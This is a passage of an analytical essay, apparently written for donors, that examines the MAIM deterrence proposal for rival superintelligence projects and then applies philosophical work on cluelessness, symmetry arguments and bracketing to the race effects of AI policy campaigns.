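Eric Schmidt, whose commission helped lay the groundwork for the 2022 chip rules, proposed a different approach to the rivalry in March 2025. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They predicted that great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to build superintelligence alone, and that the threat could keep anyone from trying.

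They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

The safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed attacking data centres in 2023, when he wrote in TIME that countries that had agreed to stop frontier AI development should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". David Abecassis recalls this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky wanted countries to use force to uphold a treaty, whereas the simplest form of MAIM doesn't need one.

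### What the strategy proposes

Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The others are nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists) and competitiveness (making sure no other country reaches superintelligence first). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr, who helped write one of the first critiques of MAIM, calls deterrence the linchpin.

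A government would have two reasons to sabotage a rival's project. If the rival kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The project most likely to provoke an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from today's research, in which AI assists people. A recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If it made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to thirty months of progress at the old pace.

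States would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and covert interference with training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the other side a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would tell each other what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying their AI projects.

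Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought states were already approaching such a stand-off, and in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they wrote that it would "become the default regime". They also urged governments to maintain it. If the forecast is right, publishing the proposal changes little, because the advice matters only if governments might otherwise do something else.

### The argument and the nuclear comparison

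The argument for MAIM has four premises:

1. Each power can see a rival's bid for dominance in time.
2. It can stop the bid.
3. It would rather stop the bid, and risk a war, than let it succeed.
4. Both sides know all this.

If these are true, a bid for dominance is futile, and a sensible government won't make one.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find none of them clearly present in MAIM. Both wrote it as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The table sorts the main differences by premise.

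| Premise | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A missile launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual and partly hidden |
| Stopping or punishing | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | An attack may only cause a delay |
| Preferring to act | The other side has already attacked | The saboteur must attack first |
| Mutual knowledge | Both sides understand the threat | Few officials have considered it |

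Hendrycks and Khoja object to this comparison because MAD relies on retaliation and MAIM on preemption. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They are right that some of the seven features don't matter for preemption. For example, a saboteur doesn't need to be identifiable, because sabotage can stop a project even if no one learns who did it.

But giving up retaliation also makes MAIM less stable. A nuclear power can wait until it is sure of an attack because its weapons will survive, whereas a state that waits too long under MAIM may lose the ability to respond at all. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the US and the Soviet Union avoided direct war when neither could gain by striking first. Iran is also an easier target than the US or China, since it has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

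### Seeing a bid in time

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, concentrates on the first premise. He is a political scientist who studies government secrecy, and he sees four difficulties:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but new algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for this reason.
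- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it.
- Many companies in many places do the research.
- The spying that reveals a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to treat it as part of the race.

A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is racing to superintelligence.

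Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real bids are rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid. Suppose also that an agency detects 90 per cent of real bids and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The chance of an alarm is then

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14,

and the chance that an alarm is real is 0.045 / 0.14, or about a third. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong twice as often as it was right.

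Abecassis is concerned about the red line, the point at which a state would act. Hendrycks proposed setting it at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Abecassis replies that this is almost the last moment to respond, and that a developer could approach it gradually without giving its rival a clear reason to act. Critics call this "salami slicing". AI already does most of the programming for Anthropic's products, so it isn't obvious what level of automation should alarm Beijing. A model built for ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research, and developers can improve it after training in ways they didn't foresee.

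Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The second point is a good one, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if there were no risk of that happening.

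Vague lines do less to prevent false alarms, though. An ambiguous threat can make a rival cautious, but it doesn't help the threatening state tell a cloud service from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja's remedy is inspection, but Abecassis has found a real problem with it. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't credibly threaten something it needs inspections to see. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that would look much like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would accept inspections because the alternative is worse. They may be right, but this is a hope about diplomacy and doesn't show that the first premise holds now.

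### Stopping it

Modern AI development is easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier developers use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

Critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. According to Abecassis, the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges probably reached only 11 per cent of those it could have affected. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

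Abecassis has also watched war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. The spying, hacking and bombing slowed both projects but did not stop either. A few war games are weak evidence, and they reflect what the players and organisers already believe.

Someone who mainly wants more time for safety research wouldn't see a delay on both sides as a failure. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to race, since it would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. But this defends MAIM as a way to slow a race rather than prevent one. Slowing the race may reduce the danger, but the two countries would still be racing, and each would now be attacking the other.

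### Preferring sabotage to waiting

The target can also deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could risk nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as proof that ambiguous deterrence works, because no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But if the threat deters China from attacking the power grid, it could also deter China from attacking a data centre. The example therefore supports their point about red lines but weakens their case that the threat of sabotage is credible.

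They answer the objection that bombing a data centre is unthinkable in peacetime by arguing that ideas about acceptable conduct change with circumstances, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they regard the bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. The government whose data centre was attacked probably wouldn't see it that way, and its view would determine whether the conflict grew.

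Delaney has put numbers on the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if America alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that America will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

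0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one researcher's guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points increases the result to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 15 per cent. Still, even 25 per cent should make MAIM's supporters uncomfortable, because they call MAIM the default.

China's willingness to attack would also depend on the capability gap. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that a state is endangered by how far behind it is, not by how capable any one country's AI is. In the basic race model, chip controls that widen the gap let the leader be more careful. If MAIM's logic is right, they also give the follower a stronger reason to attack, so a donor who finds MAIM convincing should value a campaign for chip controls less than the basic race model suggests.

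### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The "jackpot jinx" argument is that a big enough prize could tempt one government to pursue superintelligence even if both believed the threat of sabotage. Sabotage only delays or degrades a project, while superintelligence could bring almost unlimited gains, so racing looks better than restraint whatever the rival does.

Suppose a government gains *V* if its bid succeeds and loses *L* if sabotage stops it, which happens with probability *x*. The threat of sabotage deters the government only if *xL* is greater than (1 − *x*)*V*, so *x* must be above *V*/(*V* + *L*).

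| Value of success (*V*) | Cost of failure (*L*) | Sabotage must succeed more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% of the time |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% of the time |
| 10 | 10 | 50% of the time |

If a state whose bid fails loses only its investment, sabotage has to be almost certain to work to deter it. The RAND critics similarly argue that obeying the threat means giving up the programme, which is about as bad for the state as losing it to an attack, so it has little to lose by trying.

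Sabotage could be much less reliable and still deter if failure also brought a war or heavy punishment, as in the last row. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from threats against AI projects towards threats against other targets, which are more dangerous to make.

The jackpot jinx overstates its case, however, by treating the prize as infinite. No government behaves as if any chance of an infinite gain, however small, outweighs every cost. A larger prize also makes the rival more determined to prevent the bid, since it would lose more if the bid succeeded. And the winner benefits only if it can control what it builds. A government that put the chance of losing control at one in two would have to halve the value of success and subtract the expected harm of a disaster.

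Neither side's determination makes the situation calmer, though. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that each government would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's scenario, each side expects the other to attack if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. A country that thinks it can finish building superintelligence before the attack also has a reason to hurry, because the superintelligence might block the attack.

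Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM offers ways to manage them. This is partly convincing, because rivals would fear each other's projects even without MAIM, and agreed warnings are better than none. But under MAIM, governments would also have to prepare for sabotage and leave their own projects exposed to it. The reply doesn't show that these measures make war less likely.

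### What governments and strategists have done with it

Military researchers soon took the idea seriously. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers they commissioned on what could make the AGI race unstable. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, identifies the difficulty of observing thresholds as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

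Strategists have taken an interest in MAIM, but Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, judged that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in its terms so far. In his account, American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports on Chinese experts described people who expected a long competition and saw no approaching moment of defeat. This is one analyst's reading of public evidence, which would not reveal secret plans.

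The two governments' 2026 talks about a channel for AI incidents are poor evidence of MAIM's influence. They are consistent with its recommendation for better communication, but also with almost every alternative to MAIM.

### Later versions and alternatives

Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily than automated research, but countries would also have to give up some harmless uses of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues later wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal to halt dangerous advances by agreement while keeping today's safe applications.

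In a multi-sovereign version, more than two powers would threaten sabotage. Russia might have more reason than China to use it, because Russia has less chance of catching up. Having more states on watch makes a secret project harder to hide, but it also raises the risk of starting a war by mistake. If each of five states independently had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a secret project, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 97 per cent. But if each also had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be about 23 per cent.

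Other strategists reject threats of sabotage. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI development and make their societies harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient American AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race or slow it.

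These plans require opposite policies on data centres. MAIM's supporters want them exposed to sabotage, so that no state can safely make a bid for AI dominance, while Mazarr wants them dispersed and protected so that a first strike would gain nothing. His case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, in some fields years before others. If he is right, no single moment would justify a war. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a three-month lead into a thirty-month one, protected data centres could hide the kind of bid that MAIM is meant to deter.

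Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing. But weaker security also makes it easier for terrorists and criminals to steal models, which the nonproliferation part of the strategy is meant to prevent.

### Whether publishing the idea calms or inflames the race

The proposal could intensify or ease the rivalry, depending on which parts of it governments believe. Two scenarios with invented figures illustrate both possibilities.

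In the first, American officials are considering a secret crash programme to build superintelligence. They value success at 10 and put the cost of failure, including a crisis with China, at 10 as well. They think Chinese sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, so the programme looks worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

Then they read about MAIM, ask their own engineers how exposed the data centres are, and receive a private warning from Beijing. They raise their estimate to 60 per cent, which makes the programme worth −2. They drop it and propose mutual inspections, so Beijing has less reason to start its own programme.

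In the second, neither government has tried to build superintelligence alone. Chinese planners at first think there is only a 10 per cent chance that an American breakthrough would leave China at America's mercy. They put that loss at 10 and the expected harm from sabotage, mainly the risk of war, at 3. The expected loss from waiting is 1, so they wait. After reading the same paper, they put the chance at 40 per cent. The expected loss from waiting rises to 4, so they begin preparing to sabotage American data centres. American engineers find malicious code in one of them and can't tell whether it is a precaution or the start of an attack. Washington moves its most advanced work to hidden sites and prepares sabotage of its own. Beijing can now see less of that work, so it assumes the worst.

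The second scenario depends on fewer conditions, because one government can prepare for sabotage secretly and by itself, while inspections need both governments to cooperate. It is also easier to accept the paper's claim that superintelligence would bring dominance than to follow its advice on restraint, for the same reason that officials can hear two warnings about AGI and act only on the one about rivals.

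However, the paper probably added less to either scenario than its critics or admirers think. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. Aschenbrenner had also argued for dominance nine months earlier, without the advice about warnings and inspections. Compared with his argument, MAIM at least gives an official who fears a rival's project an alternative to racing.

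The first scenario depends on inspections, which gives donors another reason to fund verification research. Delaney recommends this research whether or not MAIM is a good idea. Governments don't need a charity's help to prepare for sabotage.

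## Symmetry arguments for ignoring race effects

The MAIM proposal could lead governments to inspect each other's data centres or to plant malicious code in them. A donor may meet this kind of disagreement about every project. For some projects, though far fewer than the donor would like, it is reasonable to assume that the good and bad possibilities cancel and to judge the project by its direct benefit alone. This argument comes from respected work in moral philosophy.

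### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers helping an old lady across the road. The helper delays other people by a few seconds, and as a result some of them conceive a different child that day. Everything that child goes on to do follows partly from the help. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the help itself, but nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad.

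The effects are unlikely to cancel in reality, because the sum of many independent random effects tends to drift away from zero. If each is worth +1 or −1, the total is typically about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000.

But they do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. A reasonable person gives the two stories the same probability, so together they don't change the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty "simple cluelessness".

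Cluelessness is complex when three conditions hold:

- there are reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than the other's;
- there are also reasons to think that they would tend to be substantially worse;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial. These opposing arguments are not symmetric. As Greaves points out, no plausible rule requires someone to give a claim a 50 per cent probability whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

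### The symmetry argument

For race effects, the argument goes like this:

1. An advocacy project might make the race safer or more dangerous.
2. We have no more reason to expect one than the other.
3. So the project's expected race effect is zero.
4. So only its direct benefit counts.

In the running example, the donor would value the campaign at 10 units and ignore the range from −30 to +20.

A project could intensify the race or ease it, but whether we have equal reason to expect each depends on the project. The dictator story suggests we can check by taking a story about what would happen if the donor funded the project, changing it so that the donor doesn't, and asking whether it is still as plausible.

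### A little-read paper, a chip campaign and a national project

Suppose a donor pays for a technical paper on how export law should define an advanced chip, and forty people read it. The paper could have enormous effects by accident. For example, a reader might stay late to finish it, miss a train and meet a future minister on the next one. But without the paper, the reader might equally have caught the earlier train and met the minister there. The symmetry argument works, or very nearly works, for accidental effects like these.

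But it is hard to know in advance which papers belong in this group, because who reads a paper can matter more than how many people read it. CSET's papers on chips mattered partly because some of the people who wrote them later joined the government.

A campaign for chip controls fails the symmetry check. If it succeeds, Chinese developers will have fewer American chips, and Chinese chipmakers will gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. It isn't equally plausible that not campaigning would have the same effects. The reasons for and against the campaign also differ in kind, since slower Chinese progress has to be weighed against hostility and some added risk of war over Taiwan. The campaign meets Greaves's three conditions for complex cluelessness, at least for a donor who has read the evidence and still can't weigh it.

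There is more reason to expect a call for a national AGI project to speed up the race than to slow it down, because the project is meant to reach AGI sooner and before China. Someone could speculate that silence now would lead to a panicked crash programme later, but that argument is weaker. Supporters do have reasons to hope for a good race effect, such as better security and a lead that a careful government could use for testing. These benefits might justify the extra speed, but they don't give us reason to expect less of it.

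The symmetry argument also gives an odd result for this project. Most of the project's supposed direct benefit comes from America winning the race, so a donor who counted only the direct benefit would include the value of winning but leave out the danger of competing.

### Why mechanisms break the symmetry

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, connects Greaves's distinction to how dependable a causal link is. A link is insensitive if it would hold in many different circumstances, as when a light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather. A link is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it, as when helping the old lady leads to the birth of a particular child, which depends on countless details of that day's traffic.

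Any accidental effects of a little-read paper are like the effects of helping the old lady. A chip ban's effect on demand for Huawei's chips is more like the light switch, since it would occur under many different American presidents and Chinese leaders. Once a donor can name a mechanism like that, the opposite effect is no longer equally plausible.

One exception is someone hurrying to catch a boat who reaches a fork in the road with no signpost. Their choice reliably determines whether they catch the boat, but they have no reason to prefer either road, so their cluelessness is simple. Advocates are rarely in that position, because they usually have several pieces of evidence pointing in different directions.

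Friederich thinks this is normal in work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting, because the other side would have fewer weapons left to retaliate with. A developer that tries to stay ahead of less careful rivals could speed up AGI so that it arrives before anyone knows how to align it. Both mechanisms would operate in a wide range of circumstances, but there are also good reasons to expect the intended benefit in each case.

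### Why an unknown sign does not mean zero

Even a donor with no idea whether a race effect is good or bad can't assume that its expected value is zero. Suppose the donor treats every value between −30 and +20 as equally likely. The expected race effect is then the midpoint,

(−30 + 20) / 2 = −5,

and the campaign's total value is 10 − 5 = 5. That is half of what the symmetry argument gives. There is also a 40 per cent chance that the campaign does more harm than good, because two-fifths of the range is below −10.

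A defender of the symmetry argument could object that this donor isn't really neutral about the sign, since 60 per cent of the range is below zero. So give harm and benefit equal chances, and spread the probability evenly within each. The average harm is −15 and the average benefit is +10, which gives

0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × 10 = −2.5,

for a total of 7.5. The race effect still isn't zero, because the possible harms are larger than the possible benefits. When harm and benefit are equally likely, they cancel only if they are also the same size on average.

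The gap between −5 and −2.5 illustrates an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if the evidence favours none of them. Greaves gives the example of taking a book of unknown colour from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one-half. If they are red, blue, green and so on, it is much lower. Similarly, the donor gets one answer by treating all values as equally likely and another by treating the two signs as equally likely.

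Greaves thinks a restricted version of the principle is true, because it clearly gives the right answer for an unfamiliar coin and for the stories about the old lady. But nobody has worked out what the restriction should be, and it isn't obvious how to apply the principle to a range of disputed race effects.

### Imprecise probabilities

The donor might feel that both calculations are more precise than the evidence justifies. Imprecise probabilities represent someone's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of just one. When the evidence doesn't favour any of several distributions over the others, the set includes them all.

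In the simple version of the running example, the campaign is worth 30 − 50*p*, where *p* is the probability of the bad extreme. If the donor thinks the evidence supports every *p* from 0.3 to 0.8 equally well, the campaign's expected value ranges from +15 to −10, so it is better than doing nothing for some values of *p* and worse for others. Greaves suggests modelling cluelessness as this kind of disagreement between probabilities.

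The donor then needs a rule for choosing. Under the maximality rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. This rule permits both funding the campaign and doing nothing. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that if the rule is right, many priorities that effective altruists have proposed are hard to justify. A stricter rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any distribution, so it would forbid both funding and not funding. Greaves thinks neither rule explains well why these choices feel so uncomfortable, and tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate which act is permissible.

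Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If the campaign and doing nothing were equally good, a bonus of 1 unit would make the campaign better. Here the bonus only moves the range to between −9 and +16, so the donor still can't tell which option is better.

The symmetry argument's answer of 10 units is correct only if *p* is exactly 0.4, and there is no reason to prefer that value to the others in the set. A donor who wants to leave out the race effect needs another justification, such as the one bracketing is meant to provide.

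### Effects too small to matter

A donor can also ignore a race effect because it is tiny, whatever its sign. If the race effect were between −0.3 and +0.2, the campaign's total value would be between 9.7 and 10.2, and the donor wouldn't need to know whether the effect was good or bad. This argument requires an estimate of how large the harms and benefits could be, but it doesn't assume that they balance.

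Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this kind of argument about domestic rules such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies. He estimates that the testing such rules call for would cost a company about $25 million, while training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would raise the cost of compliance to about 1 per cent of the training cost. He adds another 1 per cent for rules that safety advocates are likely to ask for next.

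By his estimate, America had ten times as much computing power as China, and the rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times. He calls the effect "so small that even the sign is uncertain". The rules could help America, because better security would protect its models from Chinese spies and tracking chips would make smuggling harder. They might also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules.

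Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If his estimate of a 2 per cent increase in costs is right, the loss on that scale is only three to six days.

Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, agrees with most of the steps but doubts the estimate. He thinks rules slow a company down by much more than the direct cost of following them. For example, about 2.5 per cent of Facebook's employees work in its legal department, but he thinks they hold the business back by far more than that. He adds that rules tend to expand over time and could put off talented recruits. Alexander's view that China is content to follow a year or two behind could also quickly become outdated if its leaders started to believe in AGI.

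Krishnan lists five things that affect the answer, including how fast AI improves and how soon China catches up. If each has four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible futures. He thinks Alexander's conclusion holds in only some of them.

Krishnan doesn't measure the hidden costs, and he concedes that most current proposals don't seem to hold companies back that much yet. But if these costs made the total ten times as large, the rules would set America back by one to two months on Alexander's scale. That could matter when Chinese models are only months behind. Alexander considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and replies that chip sales matter much more. They probably do, but a race effect much smaller than that of chip sales can still be large compared with a project's direct benefit.

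The smallness argument doesn't cover a campaign for chip controls, and Alexander doesn't claim it does. He cites an Institute for Progress projection that selling advanced chips to China would cut America's advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about 2 times. If the campaign is unlikely to change policy, its expected effect on the race is smaller, but its expected direct benefit is smaller in the same proportion.

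### Whether a best guess is enough

Greaves accepts that imprecise probabilities may be unnecessary. On the standard view, a rational donor settles on a single value of *p*, however hard it is to choose, and acts on the result. People manage this when they pick a career or decide whether to have children, even though those choices also involve conflicting reasons that are hard to weigh. Greaves thinks constant paralysis over such choices would be closer to an illness than to good reasoning.

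This is a reasonable defence of expected value, but it doesn't support the symmetry argument. A donor whose best guess for *p* is 0.5 should estimate the race effect at −5, and one whose best guess is 0.3 should estimate it at +5.

Forecasting provides some support for best guesses. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on political questions they know fairly little about, so a rough number can contain information even if the forecaster can't explain why it isn't slightly higher or lower. But forecasters can improve by finding out whether they were right. Donors have little chance to do this, because nobody will ever see how the race would have gone without a particular campaign.

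Effective altruists debated the issue during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event devoted to essays by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. DiGiovanni considers it arbitrary to settle on one precise probability. The philosopher Richard Chappell objects that this confuses how we should arrive at a probability with which probability the evidence supports. The evidence could support a precise number even if we have no reliable method for finding it. DiGiovanni replies that his claim is about the evidence itself. When he compares two precise numbers in a real case, he finds that the reasons don't favour either, even after he counts intuitions he can't put into words.

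*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism, such as doubt that the external world exists. If we gave up every conclusion we couldn't prove to a sceptic, we would have almost no beliefs left. This is a good reply to someone who demands proof that a campaign will help, but it is less useful to a donor who finds the reasons on both sides convincing.

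The arbitrariness matters more the closer the donor is to changing the decision. A donor whose best guess for *p* is 0.2 could be wrong by a wide margin and still be right to fund the campaign. But if the donor is hesitating between 0.55 and 0.65, the total is +2.5 at the first value and −2.5 at the second, so the choice of *p* determines whether to fund it.

A best guess that could easily change is also a reason to do more research before giving. Suppose the donor puts *p* at 0.5, so the campaign is worth 5 units, but expects a study to move *p* to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The campaign would then be worth +15 or −5. By waiting for the study and funding the campaign only if the news is good, the donor can expect

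0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5

units, so the study is worth 2.5. A donor who had already set the race effect to zero would see no reason to pay for it.

### Whether simple cluelessness exists

Some critics doubt that the symmetry argument works even for helping an old lady across the road. Friederich objects that Greaves's definition of simple cluelessness is too demanding because it requires the probabilities to match exactly. Someone who helps the lady is a little more likely to become her friend or fall in love with her son, so the probabilities differ slightly. He would call cluelessness simple if we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other.

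*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) goes further and argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails. DiGiovanni also thinks simple cluelessness is "fake".

If they are right, the little-read paper is no longer an easy case for ignoring race effects. A paper on chip definitions makes its forty readers slightly more likely to think about chips rather than inspections, and this could have a systematic effect on policy. To use invented figures, if a catastrophe would do a million units of harm and the paper changed its probability by one in a million, the paper's race effect would be 1 unit, which could easily be as large as its direct benefit.

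Under Friederich's definition, the donor can still ignore the paper's race effect, but only if there is no reason to expect a substantial one. The donor therefore has to argue that forty readers are unlikely to change the chance of catastrophe by even one in a million. That is probably true of most papers, but it is a claim about the size of the effect, so the donor is relying on the effect being small as well as on symmetry.

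## Bracketing race effects one cannot assess

Bracketing gives a donor a different reason to leave out a race effect. Under this decision theory, a donor chooses based on the consequences they are not clueless about and sets the rest aside. Unlike the symmetry argument, bracketing doesn't depend on the good and bad possibilities cancelling out. A donor can believe that the effects they set aside are enormous and still leave them out of the decision, because those effects don't clearly favour either option.

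*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes the bracketing rule as an alternative to maximising expected value, for cases where a donor's imprecise probabilities don't settle whether the total is positive or negative. DiGiovanni, the critic of precise probabilities, is a co-author.

### Malaria nets and a sick child's wish

Their main example, taken from Mogensen, is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. As in Greaves's example, the nets save lives and so add to the population, which could speed up economic growth or use up natural resources.

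In a simplified version, the donor can pay for nets that would save one child or for a sick child's wish, and the choice also affects future generations. Saving the child is worth 10 and the wish is worth 1. Future generations get 50 if resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent if the donor pays for nets.

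| Who is affected | Nets | Wish | Nets minus wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Sick child | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Future generations | −70 to +20 | 5 | −75 to +15 |
| Everyone | −60 to +30 | 6 | −66 to +24 |

The donor can't say which charity is better for everyone overall. Bracketing sets future generations aside and compares the charities only by their effects on the two children, so the nets come out 9 units better.

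The original example uses a range of 30 to 80 per cent for the nets, which seems to be a slip. With that range, the nets are never better for future generations than the wish, so the effect on future generations has a clear sign and we can't set it aside under the rule. Starting the range at 20 per cent gives the result that Kollin and colleagues intended.

### The rule

A location of value is a unit to which the theory assigns consequences, such as a person or a region of space and time. In the example, each child is one location and future generations are another. To compare two options, the donor goes through these steps:

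1. Take any group of locations, from a single one to all of them, and add up each option's consequences for that group.
2. Call the group a bracket-set if the comparison is clear. This means that one option is at least as good as the other on every probability distribution the donor accepts.
3. Call a bracket-set maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it.
4. Rank one option above the other if it is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one.

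If the maximal bracket-sets disagree, or if there are no bracket-sets, the rule does not rank the two options and the donor may choose either.

The malaria example has three bracket-sets: the first child, the sick child, and the two children together. Only the pair is maximal. The third step stops the donor from picking a convenient group. Considering only the sick child would favour the wish, but that comparison doesn't count because the donor can add the other child and still get a clear answer.

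If the donor can tell which option is better overall, the set of all locations is the only maximal bracket-set, so bracketing agrees with expected value.

### Why the authors prefer the top-down version

The version above is top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups with a clear comparison. Kollin and colleagues also consider a bottom-up version, which sets aside each location whose own comparison is unclear, then adds up the rest. The two versions give the same answer about the malaria nets, but their answers can differ when uncertainties about different people offset each other.

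Suppose two options affect three people, and the donor has no idea how likely some event is. The table lists what each person gets, in order.

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| B | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

Only the first person's comparison is clear, and it favours A. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leads us to choose A, although B produces 9 more units whatever happens. Top-down bracketing leads us to choose B, because the comparison for all three people together is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

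*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the other answer. On this view, reasons to help come from individual people, so the donor should ask what is better for each person before adding anything up. The first person could complain if the donor chose B, but the other two couldn't complain about either choice, since nobody knows which option is better for them.

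That view of ethics is coherent, but it would be strange for the donor in the running example to hold it, because the donor wants to do the most good and choosing A gives up 9 units for certain. The rest of this section therefore uses the top-down version.

### The chip campaign in two groups

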